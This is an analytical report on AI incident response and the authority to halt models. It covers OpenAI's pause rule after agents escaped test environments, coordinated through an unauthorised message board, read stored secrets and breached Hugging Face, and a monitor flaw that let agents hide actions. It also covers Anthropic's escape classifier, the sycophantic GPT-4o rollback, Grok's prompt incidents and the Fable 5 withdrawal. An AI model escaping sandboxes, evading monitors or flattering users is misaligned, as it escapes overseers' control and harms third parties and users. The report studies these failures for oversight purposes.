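The two 30-minute periods are easy to confuse. One is a goal for telling staff about a problem. The other is the time they have to clear the alert, and in its blog post OpenAI starts this period when responders get the page. If the company meets both, then

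time from discovery to pause = up to 30 minutes + up to 30 minutes + execution,

or about an hour plus however long the pause takes to carry out. This excludes any time before the monitors notice the problem.

OpenAI doesn't mention executive sign-off in this pause-by-default rule, which resembles the 10-minute rule at the pipeline company Enbridge. The rule also helps when the teams disagree. If security staff think an alert is false but researchers aren't sure, nobody has conclusively cleared it, so the activity should pause.

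The rule could have led to a much earlier pause on 19 July. If responders had been paged at 12:03 UTC and failed to clear the alert, the rule would have required them to pause the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets and about five hours before the actual stop began. However, the alert came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI wrote the rule for its new monitors. The comparison also assumes that staff would have put the alert in the most severe class, which they might not have done at the start.

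It's harder to tell what the rule would have changed on 27 June. The alert that day was accurate, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But the responders had found an explanation, and someone who believes that a hacking test is only producing the expected hacking might call the alert a false positive. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by defining a false positive as an alert about activity that staff can show the company authorised. Staff could not have shown this for the agents' messages, so the alert would not have counted as a false positive.

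"Expected to pause" is also weaker than "must pause". OpenAI doesn't say what happens to a team that lets the time run out, or who gives the order if all three teams are on the call. Because of these gaps, a tired responder could easily spend another half-hour waiting for someone else to decide.

### Automatic shutdown was still a plan

In August, OpenAI was still working on infrastructure that would end evaluations if staff didn't answer a page within "a short period of time". It described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal.

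OpenAI repeated this in a reply to Congress dated 31 August. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) adds that the process still relied on people. The Next Web dates the reply 2 September, the date of Casar's letter criticising it.

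Later coverage is less consistent about whether the shutdown was automatic. After OpenAI published more details of its monitoring on 29 October, a Russian-language report, РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*, said the system could automatically stop the affected work in critical cases. But Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* said the system alerts human responders, who then investigate and act. OpenAI may have finished some of its automatic shutdown tools by then. Still, the August rule relied on a person to pause the activity, and calling that pause automatic would hide the possibility that nobody responds.

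### Planned decision rights and the response in Congress

OpenAI also promised to clarify its decision rights for incidents in which a model does things the company didn't intend. These cover pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, containing the problem, telling affected parties and approving restoration. In the blog post, the company describes part of this as clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

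This addresses both decisions that went badly in the summer, the advice to continue in June and the restart in July. But in August OpenAI was still planning to assign these decisions and hadn't named the roles that would make them. The 30-minute rule covers what paged staff should do after a severe alert, but not who may approve a restart or overrule a pause.

The company also planned to list behaviours that require escalation, with a set response for each severity level. Its examples include agents coordinating without permission across separate runs. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to report the message board even if they believed the test was safe. The report might then have reached the leaders who handled the next incident. Escalation could turn into a wait for approval, so responders should be able to pause a run and escalate at the same time.

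In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says "should have". In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reported for Axios that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to weaknesses in governance as well as monitoring. I think the evidence from June supports this view, since the monitoring tool worked on 27 June but people decided to carry on.

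Rep. Greg Casar was not satisfied with OpenAI's reply, which didn't include the logs he had requested. In a follow-up letter dated 2 September, his office wrote that evaluations "were allowed to continue" after both the 27 June and 5 July alerts (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). This is accurate for June, but in July OpenAI took the shared service offline and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later, so the fault was restarting too soon.

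Casar also objects to the limits on the independent investigation. OpenAI had invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to his letter, they had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and the slow stop on 19 July. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its own staff did during those events.

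*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes another letter from House Democrats, dated 29 October. Drawing on *The New York Times*, the letter claims that two employees warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is right, giving on-call staff more authority would have solved only part of the problem, because they can't respond to alerts from monitors that aren't running.

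The same letter criticises OpenAI for firing three safety researchers over contacts with an outside safety group. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but they deny sharing anything confidential. The dispute could add to a junior responder's fear of being blamed for a needless stop, though it isn't about stopping a model.

### The September incident

A real incident tested the new system on 20 September, another Sunday, when a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The training run was still going at that point.

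Someone was therefore looking at the problem within about 18 minutes, much faster than in July, when OpenAI's agents had been on the internet for days before the company connected them to the Hugging Face breach. But the 18 minutes cover only detection and answering the page. The figures don't include when the responder stopped the run, so they don't show whether OpenAI met its 30-minute limit for pausing.

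OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which its most advanced models learn from rewards for completing tasks. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, after security repairs and improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls that the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and quotes OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

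Both pauses went much further than halting one run, and the 11 days are not evidence that on-call staff now have the power to stop everything.

The September restart seems to have been more careful than the one in July. OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its repaired environments, and they found weaknesses that the company fixed before training resumed. But outsiders had little chance to check this at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. In their 29 October letter, House Democrats still described a pause in progress and asked OpenAI to maintain it until the company has independent oversight.

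OpenAI also replayed the July incident to test its new monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents.

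I think the replay is good evidence about detection but weak evidence about the decision to stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour, so they may do worse on something new. Most importantly, a replay can't test how responders would act. On 27 June, they had two weeks' warning of the Hugging Face breach, yet the agents kept running.

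According to Diario TI, OpenAI's system starts with lightweight checks tuned to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. More careful AI reviewers then examine the flagged cases before the system decides whether to alert a person. This filtering should reduce needless pauses, but it can also screen out a real problem. The system also sends the next reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first checks clear, partly to find out what those checks miss.

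The 30-minute period can't begin if the monitors miss the activity. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

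### Anthropic's classifier stops the task first

Anthropic responded differently to its own incidents. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests at a third party, whose test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones.

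Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built during the pause. The classifier checks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's classifier ends a task without waiting for staff, who investigate afterwards, so triage and approval don't delay the halt. At OpenAI, as of August, the model could keep acting for up to 30 minutes after a severe alert while staff investigated, and possibly longer if they didn't answer. A mistaken halt by Anthropic's classifier should also do little harm, because it ends only one task and the rest of the evaluation keeps running. For the same reason, the classifier would be a poor defence against many agents working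 together, unless it catches each of them or someone responds to the first alert by stopping the whole test.

Anthropic also has evidence that people make mistakes when they clear alerts. It uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the monitors' alerts as false positives, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing an alert. Although these reviewers weren't answering pages at night, OpenAI's responders have to make the same kind of judgement in half an hour, and wrongly dismissing an alert lets the activity continue.

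If training includes automatic stops, a model that learns from rewards may learn to avoid the classifier instead of the dangerous action. Anthropic therefore modified the version it uses in training so that it doesn't encourage this. The process still relies partly on people, since some high-risk training environments had to stay paused until staff could review them.

The company asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar practices. Their monitors should end a test and flag it to a person if the model exceeds the permitted scope. An outside tester can therefore stop a run without waiting for someone at Anthropic.

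### Public products

These rules mainly cover tests and training. OpenAI refers to ending "experiments" and "evaluations", and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that these settings differ from those in which customers use its released models. Anthropic states that its practices for outside testers don't apply to customers using models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.

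OpenAI's monitors cover its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and by late October they also covered some external use. So a responder might receive an alert about a deployed model that people are using for ordinary work. But monitoring a product doesn't establish who may halt it, and OpenAI's August documents don't extend the 30-minute duty to a public service such as ChatGPT.

The published protections for public products mostly block individual requests or actions. OpenAI uses classifiers to stop dangerous cyber requests before they reach a model. It also offers automatic review in Codex, where another model checks risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm. Anthropic runs classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its generally released models. These systems can act much faster than an on-call responder, but they include no guidance on whether the responder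 should withdraw the model from all users if the protections fail.

Deciding whether to halt GPT-5.6 Sol could have been difficult. Copies of the model had taken part in the Hugging Face breach, yet OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. It later found in tests that the software and instructions it uses to run models in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack outside its permitted scope more than 100-fold. This is a good reason to keep the public version running, but OpenAI developed that test after the incident, so anyone considering a halt on 20 July would have had to decide without the result.

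Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted limits. His letter to OpenAI lists the question as unanswered, and his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) makes the same complaint about Anthropic. Without those figures, it's hard to estimate how often a 30-minute rule for deployed models would interrupt people's work or stop something dangerous.

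## Public models withdrawn at short notice: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to tests and training, but developers have also had to change or withdraw models that the public was using. OpenAI did so in April 2025, xAI in May and July of that year, and Anthropic in June 2026. None of the companies has said which employee made the decision, but the times they published give some idea of whether staff spent longer finding the problem, getting approval or carrying out the halt.

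### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

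Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday, the company was sure something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours, so the earlier version was probably back for everyone on Tuesday 29 April.

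The new instructions couldn't undo the training that had made the model so agreeable, but OpenAI could issue them on Sunday night, before the slower fix was ready. An on-call responder with permission to edit the system prompt could do the same in a future incident, and reverse the edit in the morning if it proved to be a mistake.

After OpenAI decided to roll back GPT-4o, the rollback was slow because the company moved users to the earlier version gradually to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It would presumably still have taken about a day even if a junior engineer had been free to order it alone. A full shutdown might have stopped the model's excessive flattery faster, but it would have cut off hundreds of millions of people.

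OpenAI doesn't say who ordered the prompt change or the rollback. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted on X that Sunday that fixes were on the way, so he knew about the problem by then. His post doesn't show whether he approved the rollback or whether staff needed his approval.

The two days of monitoring are easier to explain, because users' ratings from the first weekend would have been biased towards agreeable answers. OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped make the model too agreeable, since people sometimes prefer such answers. An automatic cut-off triggered by dissatisfied users, like the one in the invented antiviral drug incident, might never have gone off, because many of the people getting bad answers liked them.

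Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first post on the subject "relatively thin", compared the longer follow-up to a good outage postmortem. The follow-up explains in detail how the fault got into the model and past the company's checks. The improvements it lists all concern testing models, approving launches and telling users what has changed. OpenAI promises to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good, but it doesn't promise a faster rollback or specify who may start one at a weekend.

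### Grok's two incidents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that also replies to people in public on the social network X. It traced both of its 2025 incidents to the instructions and software around Grok and not to the underlying model, which should have made them quicker to fix than OpenAI's.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, according to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok then repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI posted an explanation on Thursday, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company had by then investigated and reversed the change. The incident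 lasted less than two days, but xAI didn't say exactly when it reversed the change or who ordered the reversal.

In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that the employee had got around its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from modifying them without review, and set up a 24/7 monitoring team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

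The first two promises should make another unauthorised change less likely, but the extra checks could slow down an emergency fix. If nobody may edit the prompt without review, a responder who discovers a bad instruction at 3 a.m. has to wake a reviewer before deleting it. A sensible exception would let responders restore the last approved prompt on their own but still require a second person to review any new text.

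xAI changed Grok's instructions again in early July, this time on purpose. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The same day, a Tuesday, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR reports that xAI removed one of the instructions that day. It also imposed a partial restriction by stopping Grok's text replies on X for a time.

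In an apology on 12 July, xAI said that a faulty update had been live for 16 hours. The update had left Grok prone to repeating the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. The 16 hours include the time before Grok had posted anything offensive. xAI didn't say how long it took to notice the posts, to decide what to do or to carry out the decision, or who made the decision.

The July incident came less than eight weeks after xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring. The monitoring team may not have been ready yet, or it may have been working and kept the incident from lasting longer. But the problem was easy to detect, because Grok's replies were public and people were sharing the worst of them. When xAI made the promise, it didn't say whether the team could turn off the replies itself.

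Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Writing a new instruction in an emergency is therefore slightly risky, because staff can't be sure what else it will change. OpenAI's Sunday night edit seems to have helped, but xAI's edits in July were followed by much worse behaviour than its staff presumably wanted. Restoring an old prompt or switching off replies is more predictable than writing a new instruction.

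### The 90-minute deadline for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a general-use version of Mythos 5, a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities. Three days later, the company withdrew both models after the US government barred it from giving foreign nationals access to them.

The government acted on a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do things its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. The times below come from Anthropic, Axios and a Politico report summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

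| Time (US Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon gives officials its report on the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, about noon | Officials first try to reach Dario Amodei, according to a person close to Anthropic |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| About 1:15 p.m. | Amodei joins the discussions |
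| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Two people familiar with the discussions told Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, in *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, that officials gave Anthropic few reasons and "just 90 minutes to comply" with the order to take down Fable. Barnes and Volz, in *Anthropic Employees Concerned After Trump Administration Orders Removal of AI Models*, reported a deadline of less than 90 minutes.

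If the period began at 1 p.m., it ended at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. Anthropic's leaders were still arguing with the government over its demand at that point. Amodei took part in three calls with officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries. The legal order did not arrive until almost three hours after the deadline.

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic's opening position was that it would do nothing because the problem wasn't real. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to resolve it. An official also told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, which would mean the company had heard about it before the 1 p.m. call.

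They also dispute why Amodei was hard to reach. Officials claimed Anthropic had told them he was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false". The person close to Anthropic said that Amodei joined within about an hour and 15 minutes and that the company had offered other senior executives in the meantime.

Those 75 minutes are one of the few published figures for how long it takes to reach an AI company's chief executive by phone. The White House was calling at midday on a working Friday, so an on-call engineer at 3 a.m. could easily wait longer. The offer of other executives would have helped only if one of them could have agreed to withdraw the model.

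### An outside order and an internal halt

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order didn't give specific details of the government's concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique finding a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software would ask.

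An on-call responder investigating an alert can normally check the logs, try the suspicious request and call the engineer who built the safeguard. By its own account, Anthropic had only verbal evidence from the government and a report it believed was the basis for the order. It could argue that this evidence was weak, but it couldn't rule out that officials knew something else. The order also gave nobody at the company a choice about whether to comply, so staff only had to work out how.

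The order was based on export controls, which restrict who may have a technology, so it covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

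An engineer trying to stop the jailbreak would probably have started with a much smaller step, such as blocking the accounts that used it or filtering the requests. Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, relied on monitoring to find and shut them down, and had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate them. None of this helped against an order based on nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. With such controls, a future order of this kind might lead to only a partial restriction.

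After the order, Anthropic also needed government approval before offering either model again, Fortune reported. If the company had halted Fable itself, its own leaders could have decided when to restore it. Fable stayed offline for about 18 days.

The order over Claude Fable 5 is a good argument for pausing voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reaches a similar conclusion even though he thinks the jailbreak claim was baseless because the researchers had done little more than ask the model to fix some code. He thinks the White House must be able to demand that a model go offline if it has a good reason, and that it deserves some deference when it says there is an emergency. The company can dispute the facts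 once the model is off.

Anthropic objects that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so the company thinks applying this standard across the industry would essentially end new releases. A rule of pausing whenever someone important complains would also be easy to abuse, especially when some complaints come from competitors. And it's hard to know whether officials would have let Anthropic restart after a voluntary pause or would have asked for the same fixes and approvals first.

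The pause-first argument still seems stronger for a short halt than for a long one. Taking Fable down for an evening while engineers examined Amazon's report would have embarrassed Anthropic and annoyed customers, but the company could have ended the halt. A company's playbook could allow a named executive on duty to accept a government request for a pause of, say, 24 hours, after which continuing it would require evidence. The playbook should also tell responders how to check that the caller is really from the government, since a company could attack a competitor by having someone pose as an official and set a 90-minute deadline.

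Anthropic believes that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if they follow a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a process broadly like this.

### What the withdrawal did to customers

Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built anything important on it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, and customers who had moved to Fable could go back to whatever they had used before, though they had no warning and some work to repair.

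People who needed Fable for tasks that weaker models did badly had no such fallback. In an open letter to the administration, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, security leaders led by Alex Stamos complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". If they were right that the risk was small, the halt, which was meant to keep software safe, made it slightly less safe for 18 days. Steptoe itself warned legal practices that rely on AI tools that they could lose another model in the same way.

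Axios reported that many foreign-born employees at Anthropic needed the models for their work. An order like this could also hinder incident response, because the engineer who best understands a safeguard may no longer be allowed to use the model it protects.

Access returned gradually. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services was still being restored. Customers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on Fable until 7 July, after which they would need usage credits. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce, which probably did not reassure businesses deciding whether to depend on the model again.

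The April 2025 rollback was much easier for ChatGPT users because it restored a version of GPT-4o they already knew and they could keep using the service during the change.

### Was approval the slowest step?

The table sets out how long each company spent on each step, as far as the published times allow.

| Incident | Finding the problem | Deciding what to do | Carrying it out | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
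| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About two days after the full release | Less than two days, from Sunday's conclusion to Monday's rollback | About 24 hours | Not public |
| Grok, May 2025 | Not public | Not public | Not public; less than two days for all three steps | Not public |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not public | Not public | Not public; 16 hours for all three steps | Not public |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon reported the jailbreak two days after release | 4 hours 21 minutes, from the ultimatum to the order | About 4 hours 40 minutes, including working out how to comply | The US government; Anthropic hasn't named who gave the internal instruction |

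Approval probably wasn't the slowest step in withdrawing GPT-4o. OpenAI took about two days to become sure of the problem and another day to roll the model back. If it became sure on Sunday evening and started the rollback on Monday morning, the decision took one night, and staff spent part of that night changing the system prompt. OpenAI's dates allow a gap of just under two days at most between becoming sure and starting the rollback, in which case the decision took about as long as the detection.

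However, "detection" in that case includes a lot of human judgement. The first sign of trouble came before the release, when testers thought the model seemed off, but whoever made the launch decision gave more weight to the users who liked it. Someone at OpenAI may well have been convinced on Saturday that there was a problem and spent a day convincing everyone else. That would look like slow detection in OpenAI's timeline, although a responder allowed to act on their own judgement could have avoided the delay. xAI's 16 hours could include a similar delay.

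The Fable case is the clearest example of the need for approval delaying a halt, since the company's leaders had the request by 1 p.m. and never agreed to it. Whether that was a failure depends on one's view of the jailbreak. Immediate approval might not have met the deadline either. If Amodei had agreed as soon as he joined at about 1:15 p.m., and the shutdown had taken as long as it did that evening, users would have lost access shortly before 6 p.m., more than three hours late.

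That estimate may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic probably spent some of the evening on legal questions and on looking for a way to keep American customers connected. A simple instruction to switch the model off for everyone should be faster. But Anthropic hasn't published how fast, and a company that might get another 90-minute deadline would want to measure this in a drill, along with how long it takes to reach someone who can approve the shutdown.

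## Offshore oil: Piper Alpha, Deepwater Horizon and stop-work authority

On the night of 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea while the managers of two platforms connected to it by pipeline waited to hear from their superiors. Both managers already had the authority to stop production without sign-off. The United States has since required offshore operators to give every worker stop-work authority, the right to stop a task they believe is unsafe without asking first. Offshore accidents are therefore a good test of whether giving people permission to stop is enough to make them do it.

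### Why Claymore and Tartan kept producing

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Occidental operated both Piper and the Claymore platform. Oil from Texaco's Tartan platform flowed to Claymore, and the combined oil then joined Piper's at a junction on the way to a terminal in Orkney. Separate high-pressure gas lines linked Piper to Tartan, Claymore and a gas platform called MCP-01.

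*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) summarizes the findings of the public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen. At about 9:45 p.m. a pump failed, and the night shift apparently started the standby pump, not knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its pressure relief valve. As little as 30 kg of condensate, a liquid that is mainly propane, leaked out and exploded. The explosion started fires that killed 167 people.

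A control room operator on Piper Alpha pressed the emergency stop almost immediately, without asking anyone. This should have cut the platform off from the oil, but the emergency valve on its export line apparently failed to close tightly. The Claymore and Tartan platforms were still pumping into the shared line, so their oil could flow back into Piper Alpha and feed the fire.

The times below are approximate, and most come from Macleod and Richardson.

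| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | First explosion; Piper soon loses contact with the other platforms |
| Shortly before 10:20 | The managers of Claymore and Tartan learn that Piper is on fire, and both keep producing |
| 10:20 | The gas line from Tartan ruptures |
| 10:40 | Tartan starts shutting down oil production |
| 10:50 | The gas line to MCP-01 ruptures |
| 11:00 | Claymore starts shutting down oil production |
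| 11:20 | The gas line to Claymore ruptures |

Lloyd's Market Association (2025) puts Claymore's stop slightly earlier, at 55 minutes after the first explosion.

After the Sea Gem rig collapsed in 1965 and killed 13 people, an inquiry called for an "unquestioned authority" on every rig, and a 1971 British law required each installation to have a registered manager in charge. The managers of Claymore and Tartan could have stopped their own production, but they waited for orders from their companies' onshore offices in Aberdeen. On Claymore, the operations superintendent urged his manager more than once to shut down, but the manager waited until he had spoken to Occidental's managers ashore.

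Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to lost communications. That explains why the managers were slow to learn about the fire, but lost communications delay a decision only if the person making it wants to consult somebody. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* suggests that the crews didn't feel they had the authority to stop production without instructions from shore, even though their managers were formally in charge.

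The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* goes further, arguing that people in the industry could not contemplate a shutdown because the losses would end the career of whoever ordered it. This is an interpretation of why Tartan kept producing, and the manager may have had other reasons, since the fire was on another company's platform and he had little information about it. But fear for his career would explain why he might want an order from above, because he would then not have to defend the cost alone.

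The inquiry put more weight on preparation. It found both managers ill prepared for an emergency on Piper, according to Vielvoye (1990) in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. They had authority over their own platforms, but no agreed procedure for a fire on a connected one.

### What an earlier stop would have changed

Stopping the flow of gas from the other platforms would have made almost no difference. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large amount of gas already in the three pipelines. Closing a valve at the far end would have left that gas in place, and the other platforms could not have burned it off in the time available.

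Stopping the oil would probably have helped. The oil that ran back onto Piper flooded one floor and spilled to the floor below, where it formed a burning pool directly under the gas lines. Macleod and Richardson think the heat of this fire led the gas lines to rupture. Less oil should therefore have meant a smaller or shorter fire, and perhaps more time before the first line failed.

However, they also consider Piper doomed after that first rupture, which came only 20 minutes after the explosion. The managers learned of the fire near the end of those 20 minutes, so even if both had stopped production at once, they would have had at most a few minutes to prevent the rupture. A stop at 10:20 might still have given men more time to escape, though nobody can say how much. At least 81 of them were sheltering in the accommodation block when it slid into the sea.

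Detection took almost all the time in which a stop could have saved Piper Alpha. The managers on Tartan then took at least another 20 minutes to decide, and those on Claymore about 40. Giving them more authority could have sped up the decisions but not the detection.

A better rule would have required a platform to stop pumping into a shared pipeline if another platform on the line went silent and staff couldn't quickly establish why. Under this pause-by-default rule, the person stopping the flow wouldn't need to know that there was a fire. The inquiry's recommendation was less specific: operators must have a procedure for shutting down production when a connected platform has an emergency, and must review it regularly.

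*The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management*, a study for Britain's safety regulator, HSE, surveyed 38 companies on how they chose, trained and assessed the managers who would take command in a crisis. A company that appoints an incident commander for its AI models has the same problem of judging who is suited to command, since someone who runs a service well on a normal day may not be good at stopping it.

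Some important decisions on Piper came well before the fire. The platform would normally have closed for three to six weeks in the summer while crews recertified its safety valves. A worker named Rae, whose account appears in a National Academies workshop report, said that in 1988 Occidental considered oil demand and income too high to stop. The night shift faced similar pressure when the pump failed because, according to Human Factors 101, all three platforms would have had to shut down without a working pump.

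Stop-work authority might not have helped the night shift, because the operators didn't know of any reason to stop work. The form recording the missing valve was in the safety office, where staff filed such forms by trade rather than location. Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable for the operators to consider restarting the standby pump, given what they knew.

### Two commanders on Deepwater Horizon

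In the Piper Alpha disaster, nobody disputed who was in charge of Claymore or Tartan, but on Deepwater Horizon it was unclear who was in charge when someone had to act. Transocean owned the floating rig, which BP had hired to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rose from the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

A long pipe called a riser connected the rig to a blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. The crew could press a button to start an automatic sequence called the emergency disconnect. It was supposed to drive two blades through the drill pipe to seal the well, then release the riser so the rig could move away. Disconnecting needlessly would be expensive, since the crew would have to reconnect the rig and repair whatever the blades had cut.

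The US Coast Guard's 2011 investigation found that the rig had two leaders. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master (the ship's captain) took charge when it was travelling or in an emergency. The Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, allowed this arrangement because of a clerical error in how it classified the vessel.

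Command was therefore supposed to pass to the master as soon as an emergency began, but somebody had to recognise the emergency and tell the others. When the explosions started, command did not pass immediately. The Coast Guard found that the master asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect, although the rig's rules by then made that the master's decision. It concluded that confusion over who was in command may have affected the decision.

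The subsea supervisor, a Transocean employee who looked after the blowout preventer, pressed the button on the bridge at about 9:56 p.m. Witnesses disagree about how he came to do so. He testified that when he told the master he was disconnecting, the master told him to calm down and said they weren't doing that, but that he went ahead anyway. The chief engineer remembered the supervisor saying he needed permission. In that version, someone called out that only the installation manager could approve the disconnect, and the manager approved it when he reached the bridge.

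According to the supervisor, the specialist at the controls overrode the most senior person in the room; according to the chief engineer, he waited for approval while the rig burned. In both accounts, people spent part of the emergency discussing who was allowed to press the button.

### The delay and the failed equipment

Drilling mud had begun spilling onto the rig floor at about 9:40 p.m., a sign that oil and gas were pushing it up. The first explosion came at about 9:49. The crew had closed some of the preventer's other valves by then, but no one started the disconnect until about 16 minutes after the mud appeared and about seven minutes after the explosion.

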